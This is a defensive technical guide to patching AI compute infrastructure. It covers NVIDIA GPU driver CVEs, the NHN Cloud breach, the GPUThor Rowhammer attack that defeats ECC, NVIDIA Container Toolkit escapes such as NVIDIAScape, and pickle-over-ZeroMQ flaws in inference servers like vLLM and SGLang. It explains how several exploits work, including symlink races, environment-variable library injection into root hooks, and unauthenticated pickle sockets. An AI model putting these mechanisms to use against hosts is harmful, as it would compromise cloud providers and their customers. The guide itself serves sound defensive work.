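| 28 January | CVE-2025-33219, kernel module | 7.8 | 535.288.01, 570.211.01, 580.126.09, 590.48.01 |
| May | CVE-2026-24187, driver | 8.8 | 535.309.01, 580.159.03, 595.71.05 |
| 30 September | CVE-2026-47574, vGPU manager | 9.9 | 615.71.09 and others |
| 7 December | CVE-2026-65152, kernel driver | 8.8 | 580.196.11, 595.112.13, 620.73.04 |

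The updates in the May bulletin fixed 14 flaws by TechRadar's count, two of them in the vGPU manager. The worst was CVE-2026-24187, the use-after-free in the display driver. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists the guest driver and the vGPU manager as affected too, so a provider of virtual GPUs had to patch both. TechRadar told Linux users to install 590.48.01, but that was the fixed version from January. Operators should take version numbers from NVIDIA's bulletin rather than from news reports.

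September's bulletin was about eight times as large, with 114 CVEs. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) counts 98 in the driver, 63 of high severity and 35 of medium. They include out-of-bounds reads and writes, use of freed memory, integer overflows and missing access checks, in both the kernel layer and the firmware. Subtracting these figures from HardverFokusz.hu's totals for the whole bulletin leaves 16 flaws in vGPU software, of which 13 are high severity, two are medium and one, CVE-2026-47574 in the Linux vGPU manager, is critical. The size of the bulletin doesn't show that the driver had got worse, because the number of flaws fixed also depends on how hard people have been looking.

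The December flaw is a faulty permission check. A user without administrator rights who can open the GPU's device files can change supposedly read-only memory that the GPU shares with the host. NVIDIA lists privilege escalation and code execution among the possible results. It credits the discovery to Eric Daniels of Modal, a company that rents out GPU computing. Such companies have good reason to look for these flaws because they run strangers' programs. Schock found no information on whether anyone had exploited the flaw. He also notes that in November researchers had published two other sets of flaws, NvRoot and ForgePtr, in NVIDIA's open kernel modules.

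The choice of branch affects how easily an operator can install these fixes. Of the branches with fixes in January, only 580 also had fixes in both May and December. The 570 and 590 branches were no longer getting fixes by May, and Schock's list for December includes neither 535 nor 615. An operator who installed 615.71.09 in September would have had to change branches ten weeks later to get the December fixes.

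Linux distributions add a further delay. ZeroPath found that SUSE still marked several of its NVIDIA driver packages as affected after NVIDIA had released the May fixes. Operators who install drivers only from a distribution's repository have to check that repository as well as NVIDIA's bulletins.

### The NHN Cloud breach

NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, runs the country's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. The center has operated since October 2023 and serves around 200 institutions and commercial clients, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026). On 6 December 2026, the company announced that someone had gained access to its service and installed malware.

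ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026) reports that the earliest intrusion attempt NHN Cloud has found came at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November, but that the company is still working out when the attacker got in. The company blocked the attacker's addresses, isolated the machines involved and reported the breach to the Korea Internet & Security Agency. It restored access to its API in all regions on the morning of 7 December.

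According to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach*, NHN Cloud says the attacker used a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to get into a container. The company later found malicious code on some hypervisors, and virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with an outside system. At the time of the report, it had not explained how the attacker moved from the container to the hypervisors or confirmed any leak of personal data.

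The first step is odd as described, because a driver flaw normally helps someone who already runs code in a container to get out of it. NHN Cloud may mean that the attacker used the flaw to enter another customer's container, or a brief notice may have merged two steps into one. Either way, the attacker probably could already run a program on a GPU machine, and the company hasn't said how.

The attacker may not have needed a second driver flaw to reach the hypervisors either. ThreatRoundup reports that NHN Cloud disabled the API of a compromised management tool and revoked privileges the company believed had leaked. Stolen administrator credentials could have given the attacker access to several hypervisors at once. Because of that possibility, the breach is not yet good evidence that a driver flaw alone can break the isolation between virtual machines.

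*Удар по фундаменту ИИ. Через драйверы NVIDIA взломали национальный ИИ-центр Южной Кореи* (Antipov, 2026) reports that NHN Cloud had still not named the flaws on 8 December. The company has also not disclosed the driver version, the malware or the number of customers affected. It says it applied patches, but not which ones. ThreatRoundup lists five serious flaws from NVIDIA's September bulletin but says nobody outside knows whether the attacker used any of them. NVIDIA published its December fix one day after NHN Cloud's notice, but no report connects the two.

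If the flaw was one from September, the company had about two months to install a fix, and the lesson would be to patch faster. Faster patching would not have helped if no fix existed on 29 November. In that case, the restrictions on outgoing traffic and the separation between customers would have mattered more.

NHN Cloud published two outside addresses for customers to look for in their logs. KBY Technologies cautions that a match warrants investigation but doesn't prove a break-in, and that a machine with no matches may still have been compromised, since the attacker may have used other addresses.

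### Installing a fixed driver

OSG (2026), a network that pools computers for scientific research, told its members in May to first patch shared machines and those that run outsiders' programs. The update goes as follows on each group of machines.

1. **Choose a release.** The safest choice is the fixed release in the branch already installed, because it changes the least. If that branch has no fix, the operator has to change branches, and some hardware limits the options. The 580 branch is the last to support NVIDIA's Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations, so a server with V100 cards cannot move to 595.

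2. **Check compatibility.** CUDA is rarely a problem, because newer drivers run applications built with older toolkits. On servers that connect their GPUs through NVSwitch chips, the Fabric Manager service must have the same version as the driver. For virtual GPUs, the operator has to look up the matching pair. In May, ZeroPath listed vGPU release 19.5 with guest driver 580.159.03, and release 16.14 with 535.309.01. Updating the host first is usually best, since a newer manager generally accepts somewhat older guest drivers, but NVIDIA's release notes have the final word on each pair.

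3. **Test on a few machines.** The test should use real work, such as an hour of training across several GPUs and a normal load on an inference server. Comparing speed with the old driver matters as much as looking for crashes. The test group needs at least one machine of each hardware type.

4. **Drain the jobs.** The operator tells the scheduler to send no new work to a machine and waits for the current jobs to finish. Virtual machines can sometimes move to another host while they run.

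5. **Load the new driver.** Installing the package replaces the files on disk, but the old kernel module stays in memory, flaws included, until the machine reloads it. The kernel can't unload a module while any program has the device open, and monitoring tools often do. Rebooting is slower but avoids hunting for those programs.

6. **Return the machine to service.** Before reopening the machine, the operator confirms that every GPU is visible, that the running driver has the new version and that a short test job succeeds.

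Operators usually don't need to rebuild their container images. The container toolkit supplies libcuda from the host, so a container picks up the new version when it restarts. But if a machine is only half updated, with the new libraries on disk and the old kernel module still in memory, programs that start afterwards can fail because the versions don't match.

### What an update costs

Most of the cost of patching GPU drivers is idle hardware. A hypothetical cluster has 64 servers with eight GPUs each, and an hour of one GPU is worth $3. Each server stands idle for an average of two hours while its last jobs finish, and the update takes another hour. That hour is fairly generous, because *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 0.3 hours to reset a GPU server in the cloud. An engineer spends eight hours patching the whole cluster, at $100 an hour.

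- Idle GPUs = 64 × 8 × (2 + 1) × $3 = $4,608
- Engineer = 8 × $100 = $800
- Total = $5,408

Four such updates a year would cost $21,632. At $3 per GPU-hour, a year of the same GPUs' time is worth about $13.5 million, so patching would cost about 0.16% of that. Updating four servers at a time takes 48 hours and keeps 6.25% of the cluster out of service throughout.

The cost of an update depends mainly on how long servers wait for jobs to finish. If the average wait is 12 hours instead of two, one update costs $20,768. Limiting how long jobs can run, or requiring them to save their progress regularly, would therefore save more than speeding up installation. The total also leaves out the cost of a bad update that breaks jobs across the whole cluster, which the test machines are meant to prevent.

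### When a training run cannot stop

A training run that spans many servers for weeks will not finish in time for a patch. But large runs normally save checkpoints (copies of the weights and everything else needed to continue) because hardware failures interrupt them anyway. The team can save a checkpoint, stop the run, update all its servers at the same time and resume. If the update takes an hour and stopping and restarting take another half hour, the interruption costs a run on 256 GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour 256 × 1.5 × $3 = $1,152.

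Stopping a run to update the driver sets it back only a little, so when a team says a run "cannot stop", it has usually never tested a restart. The team should test one on a small copy of the run before updating, because a checkpoint that won't load would set the run back far more than the update. Updating all the servers together avoids running one job across two driver versions.

Sometimes a delay of days is still justified, for example when a run is about to finish. The operator can then reduce the number of people who could use the flaw:

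- Move other customers' jobs off those servers and accept no new ones.
- Close user accounts on those servers that the run doesn't need.
- Allow no new container images, packages or model files from outside.
- Block outgoing connections except those the run needs.

These steps work reasonably well against a local flaw, because the attacker has to run a program on the machine to exploit it. They don't help if malicious code is already in the training job. The operator should also have the new driver ready to install whenever a hardware fault stops the run. If there is evidence that attackers are using the flaw, the operator should stop the run at its next checkpoint.

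### Bit flips that a driver update cannot repair

A driver update can't change how memory chips behave, so it leaves GPUs open to Rowhammer attacks such as GPUBreach, which flip bits by repeatedly accessing neighboring rows of memory. According to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), NVIDIA told customers in July 2025 that error correction (ECC) prevented the problem. But in August 2026 Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto published GPUThor, an attack that works with ECC on.

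GPUThor produces far more bit flips than earlier attacks. Memory chips counter these attacks by tracking rows that programs access heavily and refreshing the neighboring rows. Earlier attacks on GPUs overwhelmed this tracking with decoy rows, which they accessed about as often as the rows that caused the flips. Lin and colleagues found that the chips on these cards make these protective refreshes only about once in every 72 of the memory's regular refresh intervals. Between those refreshes, they accessed the rows that cause flips up to 6.6 times as often as earlier attacks did.

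In tests with ECC off, four workstation cards with GDDR6 memory (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) had between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte. The A6000 had about 114,000, compared with 45 for GPUBreach. On that card, an attacker needed 1.1 minutes to find a usable flip and become root, compared with nearly 22 hours using an older method.

ECC on these cards adds one check byte to every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit or detect two. Three flips can produce the same check result as a single flip somewhere else. When that happens, the hardware flips a fourth bit, reports a successful correction and passes on the corrupted data.

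Lin and colleagues could test the attack with ECC on only on the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a provider that didn't let customers switch ECC on. They attacked four banks, or sections, of the A6000's memory and recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it got wrong without warning. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports root access with ECC on for all four cards, which goes beyond the experiment.

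The single silent error was enough for an attack because flips tend to recur in the same cells. The researchers could place one of the GPU's page tables in the weak spot and then corrupt that table, which gave them root on the host with both ECC and the IOMMU switched on. Finding a usable spot took about four days, after which they gained control of memory in less than two minutes.

An attacker can also exploit the detected errors. After a double flip, programs on the GPU keep running for up to 10 milliseconds before the driver stops them. Lin and colleagues used that time to gain root access, though only with the IOMMU off. An attacker who only wants to cause damage can trigger these errors about once an hour, and each one stops every program on the card until a reset. With 1.02 hours between errors and 0.3 hours for each recovery, the server is unavailable for 0.3 ÷ (1.02 + 0.3) = 22.7%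 of the time, or about five and a half hours a day.

The attack caused no flips on any of the cards the team tried with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type on NVIDIA's largest data-center GPUs, or on those with GDDR6X or newer GDDR6. That is reassuring, but it shows only that this team's access patterns didn't work on those cards. Untested cards are harder to judge. OSG (2026) noted in August that its network had included A10 cards, which also use GDDR6 and which NVIDIA had not confirmed as vulnerable. The A10 belongs to the same Ampere generation as the four cards that did have flips, so it would be unwise to assume it is safe.

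The researchers told NVIDIA and the major cloud providers on 29 April, and NVIDIA asked them to keep the work private until 25 August. According to OSG's summary, NVIDIA's new notice recommends using ECC together with an active IOMMU, choosing data-center cards where security matters most, monitoring for memory errors and reviewing who shares each GPU. OSG adds that a driver update alone does not fully fix the problem. Nobody has assigned the problem a CVE, so scanners won't alert operators to it.

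NVIDIA says in its notice that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the demonstrated route to the host. That is true of the attack that uses detected errors, but Lin and colleagues used the silent error to get root with the IOMMU on. They reused the GPUBreach method for that final step, and NVIDIA could probably make it harder with better checks in the driver. Even then, the attacker would still control the GPU's memory, including any other customer's data on the card.

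Monitoring also has gaps. The card sets aside a faulty memory row only after detecting an error, so a silent error doesn't leave that evidence. The counter of corrected errors also becomes unreliable after a few thousand. A sudden rise in the counter is still worth investigating, because an attacker searching for usable bit flips will usually cause many ordinary ones first.

Switching on ECC is still worthwhile because it lengthens an attack from about a minute to days. An operator with any of the four cards should keep them for its own staff's jobs and give outside customers cards with HBM. If that isn't possible, each customer should at least have their own card, inside a virtual machine.

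## Patching the software that gives containers access to GPUs

A container can normally access only its own files, so a program inside it can't use a GPU until software on the host makes the driver's device files and libraries available inside the container. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit does this for NVIDIA GPUs. Since September 2024, NVIDIA has fixed several flaws in the toolkit, at least three of which let whoever built a container image take over the machine that ran it.

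Many operators have the toolkit without having chosen to install it. According to Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, it comes with many AI platforms and ready-made machine images. The GPU Operator, NVIDIA's software for managing GPUs in Kubernetes clusters, installs it automatically. Like the driver, the toolkit is on the host, so scans of container images won't find it.

### What happens when a container starts

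Docker, a widely used program for running containers, leaves the work of creating them to a smaller program called runc. The toolkit puts a thin wrapper in front of runc. Starting a container then goes as follows, in the accounts given by NVIDIA and Wiz:

1. Docker writes a configuration file from the operator's options and the settings stored in the image.
2. The toolkit's wrapper adds its hooks to that file and passes it to runc.
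3. runc gives the container its own view of files and processes, then calls the hooks.
4. The hooks run on the host as root. They find the driver's devices and libraries and mount them in the container, which makes them appear among the container's own files.
5. runc applies the remaining security restrictions and starts the container's program.

The fourth step is the dangerous one because the hooks handle untrusted files before some of the container's restrictions take effect.

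### A first patch that was incomplete

Some images include NVIDIA's compatibility libraries, which let newer CUDA software run on an older driver. The toolkit used to look for these libraries inside the image and mount them where programs would find them.

In CVE-2024-0132, the toolkit checked that every path it would mount lay inside the container, then mounted the paths one at a time. Wiz found that the first mount could change what the next path pointed to. A malicious image could pass the check with an ordinary file, then replace it with a link to the host's root directory. The toolkit would follow the link and mount the host's entire filesystem inside the container. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use race, because the attacker changes the file after the program checks it but before the program uses it.

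At first the attacker could only read the host's files. But those files included the socket through which programs send Docker commands, and Linux lets a program write to a socket even on a read-only filesystem. The attacker could use the Docker socket to start a new container with full rights over the host.

Wiz reported the flaw on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a fix in version 1.16.2 on 26 September, but the fix was incomplete. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reports the company discovered this in October while studying the patch, whereas Wiz credits NVIDIA's security team. NVIDIA disclosed the remaining hole as CVE-2025-23359 on 12 February 2025 and fixed it in version 1.17.4. In the 139 days between the two announcements, an attacker could still escape from containers on a machine running 1.16.2, but a scanner looking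 for CVE-2024-0132 would have reported that machine as fixed. Wiz withheld the technical details until the second fix was out, which probably limited the harm.

The second fix stopped the toolkit from mounting an image's compatibility libraries by default. AWS's *Release Notes Archive* shows that Amazon moved one of its deep-learning machine images to toolkit version 1.17.4 within a week and told users to add the libraries to their containers' search path themselves. AWS said that customers of SageMaker, its hosted machine-learning service, might also have to update their running services.

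NVIDIA added a setting called `allow-cuda-compat-libs-from-container` for anyone who needed the old behaviour. Switching it on removes the protection, as NVIDIA warns in the CVE record reproduced by GCVE (2025). A machine running 1.17.4 with this setting on can therefore pass a version check and still have the flaw.

Operators should treat the first patch for a flaw like this as provisional. If they banned outside images while waiting for the patch, it makes sense to keep the ban for a few weeks afterwards. They also need to watch for new CVEs in the same component, since a scanner won't link a new CVE to the original one.

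### NVIDIAScape

Version 1.17.5 brought the compatibility feature back in a different form. *Add CUDA forward compatibility hook* (Lezar, 2025) proposed a hook that writes a small configuration file in the container and mounts nothing. Lezar correctly noted that this avoided the flaws behind the first two CVEs, and he merged the change the next day. But the hook had a different weakness, CVE-2025-23266, which Wiz reported in May 2025 at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin and named NVIDIAScape.

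The weakness involves environment variables, named settings that a program normally inherits from the program that started it. One of them makes Linux load an extra library into a program as it starts. Developers use it for debugging, but it is dangerous in a program that runs as root.

To attack a host, someone builds an image that contains a malicious library and sets this variable to the library's location. When a user starts the image, Docker copies the image's variables into the container's configuration, as it normally does. In *NVIDIA Container Escape CVE 2025-23266 (aka NVIDIAEscape)*, kidbomb traced the flaw to the toolkit, which added its hook without specifying any variables for it. A hook of this type then inherits the variables meant for the container. Linux loaded the attacker's library into the hook, which could find it because the hook was already working in the container's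 filesystem. The library's code ran as root on the host before the container's own program started.

The attack needs no memory error or lucky timing, and Wiz defined its demonstration image in only three lines. NVIDIA announced the fix, version 1.17.8, on 15 July 2025, and Wiz published its demonstration two days later.

The fix gives each hook its own list of environment variables, containing only a harmless debugging variable, so the hook no longer inherits the image's variables. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* call 1.17.8 a "bugfix release" and record the change only as the addition of that debugging variable. An operator who read those notes but not the security bulletin would have had no reason to update quickly.

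### Who was exposed and what they could do

NVIDIA's bulletin, reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025), scores NVIDIAScape at 9.0. It lists the toolkit up to 1.17.7 and the GPU Operator up to 25.3.0 as affected, with fixes in 1.17.8 and 25.3.1. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* also lists Operator 25.3.1 as affected, probably by mistake, since NVIDIA names it as the fixed version.

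Toolkit versions before 1.17.5 are affected only if they use the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way of describing devices to container software. The two earlier flaws did not affect CDI users, so neither using CDI nor avoiding it protected against all three.

As a workaround, NVIDIA said operators who couldn't update at once could switch off the new hook by setting `disable-cuda-compat-lib-hook` to true in the toolkit's configuration file or by passing the same option to the GPU Operator. Containers built for a newer CUDA version than the host's driver supports might then stop working, but this has little effect on operators who keep their drivers current.

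The workaround is easy to get wrong. NVIDIA's bulletin places the configuration file in `/etc/nvidia-container-toolkit/`, but its record for CVE-2025-23359 and kidbomb's test machine both have it in `/etc/nvidia-container-runtime/`. An operator who edits a file that the toolkit doesn't read gets no protection. Installations older than 1.17.5 that use CDI need the update, because those versions don't contain the hook that the workaround switches off.

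SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* reports that Wiz analysed more than 100,000 public cloud environments and predicted that about 37% "could be vulnerable". The Hacker News dropped the qualification and said the flaw affects 37% of them. An environment is presumably one organisation's set of cloud accounts, and a single old copy of the toolkit would be enough for it to count. The figure doesn't measure the share of GPU machines that were vulnerable or how many of them ran strangers' images. Wiz had given a similar figure, over 35%, for the 2024 flaw, so both estimates probably reflect how common the toolkit is.

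Attackers can exploit this flaw whether or not the host is reachable from the internet, because the attack arrives inside an image. Wiz advised giving priority to patching hosts that run public or untrusted images. CISA's labels were little help in those first days. According to GCVE (2025), the agency recorded exploitation as "none" rather than "proof of concept" on 18 July, although Wiz had published its demonstration the day before.

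### The 2026 flaw and the cost of updating

In July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed another time-of-check race, CVE-2026-24260. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists its score as 8.5. NVIDIA's description is too brief to show whether the flaw is in the same code as the 2024 one. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists 1.19.1 as the fixed version and includes no workaround, so updating is the only direct remedy.

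| Flaw | Disclosed | Score | Fixed toolkit | Fixed GPU Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 9.0 | 1.16.2 (incomplete) | 24.6.2 (incomplete) |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | 8.3 | 1.17.4 | 24.9.2 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | 9.0 | 1.17.8 | 25.3.1 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | 8.5 | 1.19.1 | Later than 26.3.1 |

The table leaves out lesser flaws, such as CVE-2025-23267, which lets a crafted image tamper with data or crash the host. Cybersecurity Help's *SUSE update for nvidia-container-toolkit* lists nine vulnerabilities covered by a single update from the Linux distributor SUSE.

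OffSeq, which tracks vulnerabilities, had found no reports of attacks using the 2026 flaw by 13 November. Version 1.19.1 had fixed the flaw months earlier, but OffSeq's page lists no fixed version and includes AI-suggested advice for the period "until an official fix is released". Operators who depend on a distribution's packages did have to wait for a fix, but not for months. Amazon Linux released its fixed package on 20 July, 19 days after the disclosure, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026).

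Updating the toolkit is much less disruptive than updating the driver. The toolkit's hooks run only when a container starts, so an operator can usually replace the package while existing jobs continue, and new containers will use the fixed version. A short test on one machine is still worthwhile, since version 1.17.7 broke some setups that called the toolkit's tools directly.

Operators should update the toolkit's four packages together, because NVIDIA's packaging rules allow newer versions of the two library packages alongside older versions of the other two. If the main packages are pinned, a routine update can leave the old hook program in place while other parts of the toolkit show a new version number. Updating also doesn't remove an intruder who has already escaped from a container, so a host that ran untrusted images needs a check for signs of a break-in or a clean reinstallation.

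### Patched containers or separate virtual machines

After both the 2024 and 2025 flaws, Wiz warned that containers "are not a strong security barrier" and advised separating customers with at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. Wiz sells cloud security, but it has good evidence for this advice. It found that it could have attacked several cloud providers' systems through CVE-2024-0132, and in some cases the flaw would have given an attacker control of a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by different customers.

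Wiz also found that CVE-2024-0132 affected gVisor, Google's software for isolating containers more strictly. gVisor made the attack harder by placing a program between the container and the host's kernel, but the flawed mounting could still bring the host's files into the container. The last step, taking control through Docker's socket, needed changes to work on some Linux distributions.

If each customer has a separate virtual machine, the toolkit runs inside it, so a flaw in the toolkit or driver exposes only that customer unless the attacker can also escape the virtual machine. This makes patching easier in one respect, because a customer who doesn't update the toolkit mainly endangers their own data. But there are more copies of the driver and toolkit to update, and the provider still has to patch the host.

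The largest cost of giving each customer a virtual machine is usually the extra GPUs needed when customers no longer share them. Suppose twelve customers share a server with eight GPUs because none of them keeps a GPU busy all day. If each gets a virtual machine with its own GPU, the provider needs four more GPUs, which at $3 per GPU-hour cost 4 × 24 × 365 × $3 = $105,120 a year. Dividing GPUs among the virtual machines avoids this expense but adds NVIDIA's virtual GPU manager, which has also had serious flaws. If customers already rent whole GPUs, the change costs little beyond the work of managing the virtual machines.

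Code can escape from virtual machines too. In October 2026 Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai disclosed PwnEscape, a flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that code inside a virtual machine could read the host's memory by sending the host malformed network packets. Yibelo showed this on the live service of Vercel, a cloud company that runs each customer's code in a small virtual machine. Each packet returned about 32 bytes, so reading a megabyte would take roughly 33,000 packets.

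Yibelo also crashed a host and gained root on it, but only on his own test machines. Vercel said nobody had shown access to customers' files or secrets, and there were no reports of real attacks. The kernel's developers describe their fix as an extra layer of defence rather than a complete repair, so here too operators should expect another patch.

Sharing folders with a virtual machine creates a weakness similar to the one in the toolkit. Docker Sandboxes, a product that isolates AI agents, had two such flaws in September 2026, with severity scores of 9.4 and 8.7. A malicious guest could use links to escape the shared workspace and reach files on the host, according to Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026). Docker advised users who couldn't update to work on a cloned copy of the files and give the guest no additional writable access to the host's folders.

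Separating customers doesn't replace patching, since hypervisors can also be compromised, as ThreatRoundup reports happened in the NHN Cloud breach. Even so, a provider whose customers choose their own images should give each customer a virtual machine, because a new toolkit flaw would otherwise expose every customer on the host until the update arrives. A company whose own staff build all the images can reasonably stay with containers if it installs toolkit fixes within days and blocks outside images. If it must run an outside image, it can set aside a machine with no other users, no valuable credentials and no access to the rest of the cluster, and reinstall that machine afterwards.

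## Patching frameworks and inference servers

Between 2024 and 2026, security researchers found much the same flaw in at least eight inference servers. The servers' own processes exchanged messages in pickle, a format that can carry code, without checking who had sent them. Developers fixed this in different ways, and several fixes were incomplete.

### How a server divides its work

A large model often doesn't fit on one GPU. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights alone take 140 GB, and many data-center GPUs have only 80 GB of memory. The server therefore starts a worker process for each GPU and splits the model among them. In tensor parallelism, every worker holds a slice of each layer, and the workers combine their results as they go. In pipeline parallelism, each worker holds a few whole layers and passes its output to the next worker. Another process, the scheduler, decides which users'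 requests to run together and sends the workers instructions. According to an answer on vLLM's forum, the server opens several network sockets for each of these processes.

Some operators also run the stages of answering a request on separate machines. *Introducing the Valkey Large Object Module* (Subbarao, McGehee and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model computes a key vector and a value vector for every token (a word or part of one) at every layer. The server saves these vectors in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. One group of machines can read prompts and build the cache while another uses it to write the answers.

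These caches are large and have to move between machines quickly. In a model with 80 layers, eight pairs of vectors per layer and 128 two-byte numbers per vector, each token needs 80 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes about 3.3 GB.

The instructions that go with this data are tiny by comparison. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016*, vLLM's older engine sent tensors (large arrays of numbers) through PyTorch's distributed functions and sent only descriptions of them through ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs.

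PyTorch's developers left out authorization for the sake of speed. That is a reasonable argument for gigabytes of tensors but a weak one for control messages, because verifying a few kilobytes takes microseconds, while a large model typically needs tens of milliseconds to produce a token. Habit probably mattered more than speed, since processes on one machine can communicate without outsiders listening, and developers kept the same code when they spread the processes over several machines. ZeroMQ can authenticate and encrypt messages, but only if the developer turns those features on.

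### ShadowMQ

In 2024 Oligo Security examined Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. Llama Stack received messages with `recv_pyobj`, a function in ZeroMQ's Python library that passes whatever it receives to pickle. The socket was open to the network and had no authentication, so anyone who could reach it could run commands on the server.

Checking an object after pickle has rebuilt it doesn't help, because any code in it has already run. LMDeploy had the same pattern in code for splitting work between machines, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-76850*. It checked that each message was of the expected type only after unpickling it.

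Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, and named the pattern ShadowMQ. It has good evidence that developers copied some of this code, since SGLang took a file from vLLM and Max Server borrowed from both projects. Oligo doesn't show that anyone copied Meta's code, though The Hacker News calls the Llama Stack flaw the root cause of the others. Some developers may well have made the same mistake independently, because `recv_pyobj` comes with the library.

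Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some clearly belonging to production inference servers. Other software uses ZeroMQ too, and a program with an open socket may not use pickle, so the count is better evidence of careless network settings than of how many AI servers were vulnerable.

### What each fix left open

By November 2025, when Oligo published its findings, four projects had responded in four different ways.

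| Software | CVE | Response | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | JSON instead of pickle | Strangers may still be able to send valid messages |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | A new engine by default | Operators can switch the old engine back on |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Message authentication | A process with the key can attack the others |
| Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | msgpack instead of pickle | Custom data types may bring back unsafe code |

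JSON holds only simple data such as text, numbers and lists, so decoding it can't call a function or run other code. The receiving program builds the object itself from the fields it expects. But using JSON doesn't restrict who can connect. In a separate vLLM flaw described in Red Hat's *CVE-2025-30202*, a ZeroMQ socket was open on every network interface, so outsiders could connect and read internal traffic, potentially including users' requests.

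Oligo lists the vLLM flaw as fixed, although the developers chose to leave it in the old engine, V0. According to their advisory in OSV, it affects V0 only when it runs across several machines, where the secondary machines connect to the main one and unpickle what it sends. An attacker has to control the main machine or impersonate it on the local network, and can then take over the others. OSV lists 0.10.0 as the fixed version without explaining what changed. The new engine, V1, doesn't have this flaw, but vLLM's security guide still describes all traffic between machines as insecure by default.

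NVIDIA added HMAC, a method of authenticating messages, in TensorRT-LLM 0.18.2. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each message, and the receiver repeats the calculation and rejects any message whose code doesn't match. This works only if the receiver checks the code before deserializing the message and the key stays secret. HMAC doesn't encrypt the message. An attacker who takes over one worker also gets the key and, if the messages are still pickles, can run code on the other workers.

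Replacing pickle in an existing program can be difficult. On GitHub, a contributor to KTransformers, another inference server, proposed using JSON, safetensors and HMAC instead. An automated reviewer pointed out that JSON couldn't represent some of the scheduler's objects. Each process also generated its own random HMAC key, so the processes would have rejected each other's messages.

KTransformers has had more than one advisory for the problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026), from April, covers a pickle flaw in versions up to 0.5.3. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026), from July, describes what appears to be the same socket and lists versions up to 0.6.3 as affected. An operator who upgraded to 0.6.0 after reading the first advisory would still have been vulnerable.

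### SGLang after ShadowMQ

Oligo reported in November 2025 that Sarathi-Serve, a research project, was still vulnerable, and that SGLang's maintainers had acknowledged its analysis but released incomplete fixes.

In February 2026 Igor Stepansky of Orca Security reported two more places where SGLang unpickled messages from the network. CVE-2026-3059 is in the part that runs image-generating and other multimodal models, and CVE-2026-3060 is in a feature that moves the encoding of inputs to a separate process. Both score 9.8. An ordinary text-only server isn't vulnerable to either, because the operator has to enable those features.

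The multimodal server automatically opened a message port, numbered one higher than its web port. SGLang had a setting for this port's address, but the code ignored it and listened on every interface, so an operator who chose a private address could still have been exposed.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and software makers handle vulnerability reports, found a third flaw, CVE-2026-3989. It is in a script that replays the records SGLang saves after a crash, and it scores 7.8 because the attacker has to get someone to open a malicious file.

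CERT/CC got no reply from SGLang's maintainers and wrote a patch itself. The patch made the port listen only on the local machine and switched its messages to msgpack, a compact binary format. The server still fell back to pickle if a message wasn't valid msgpack, so an attacker who could reach the port could still send it a pickle. Orca considered this acceptable for a transition because other machines could no longer connect to the port, but pointed out that the new format alone would not have stopped a remote attack.

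SGLang's developers chose a different repair, which keeps pickle but filters what it may load. zwang86 (2026) proposed it in *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989*, and the developers merged it on 27 March. Orca's report still says there is no patch, but CERT/CC updated its note in April to say that version 0.5.10 addresses all three flaws.

The filter was incomplete. In July CERT/CC published six more SGLang flaws reported by Apoorv Dayal. One of them let an attacker get around the filter's denylist through an address for loading adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. A denylist has to name every dangerous function, and Python programs can reach a great many functions, so an attacker needs only one that the developers missed.

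More flaws appeared in other parts of the program:

- In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described three flaws in multimodal mode. One was another use of pickle on a port open to every interface.
- In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) covered an unprotected ZeroMQ socket in a backup feature for models split into specialised parts called experts. It scored 9.1.
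- In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) recorded a critical flaw that let remote attackers run Python code through a filter function. It affects versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22.

An operator who upgraded to 0.5.10 in April and did not update again was therefore left with a different critical flaw. Orca had counted more than 20 uses of pickle's loading function in SGLang's code, which made further reports likely. By July the developers were moving SGLang to msgpack, but pickle was still the default. Operators could turn pickle off with the setting `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC`.

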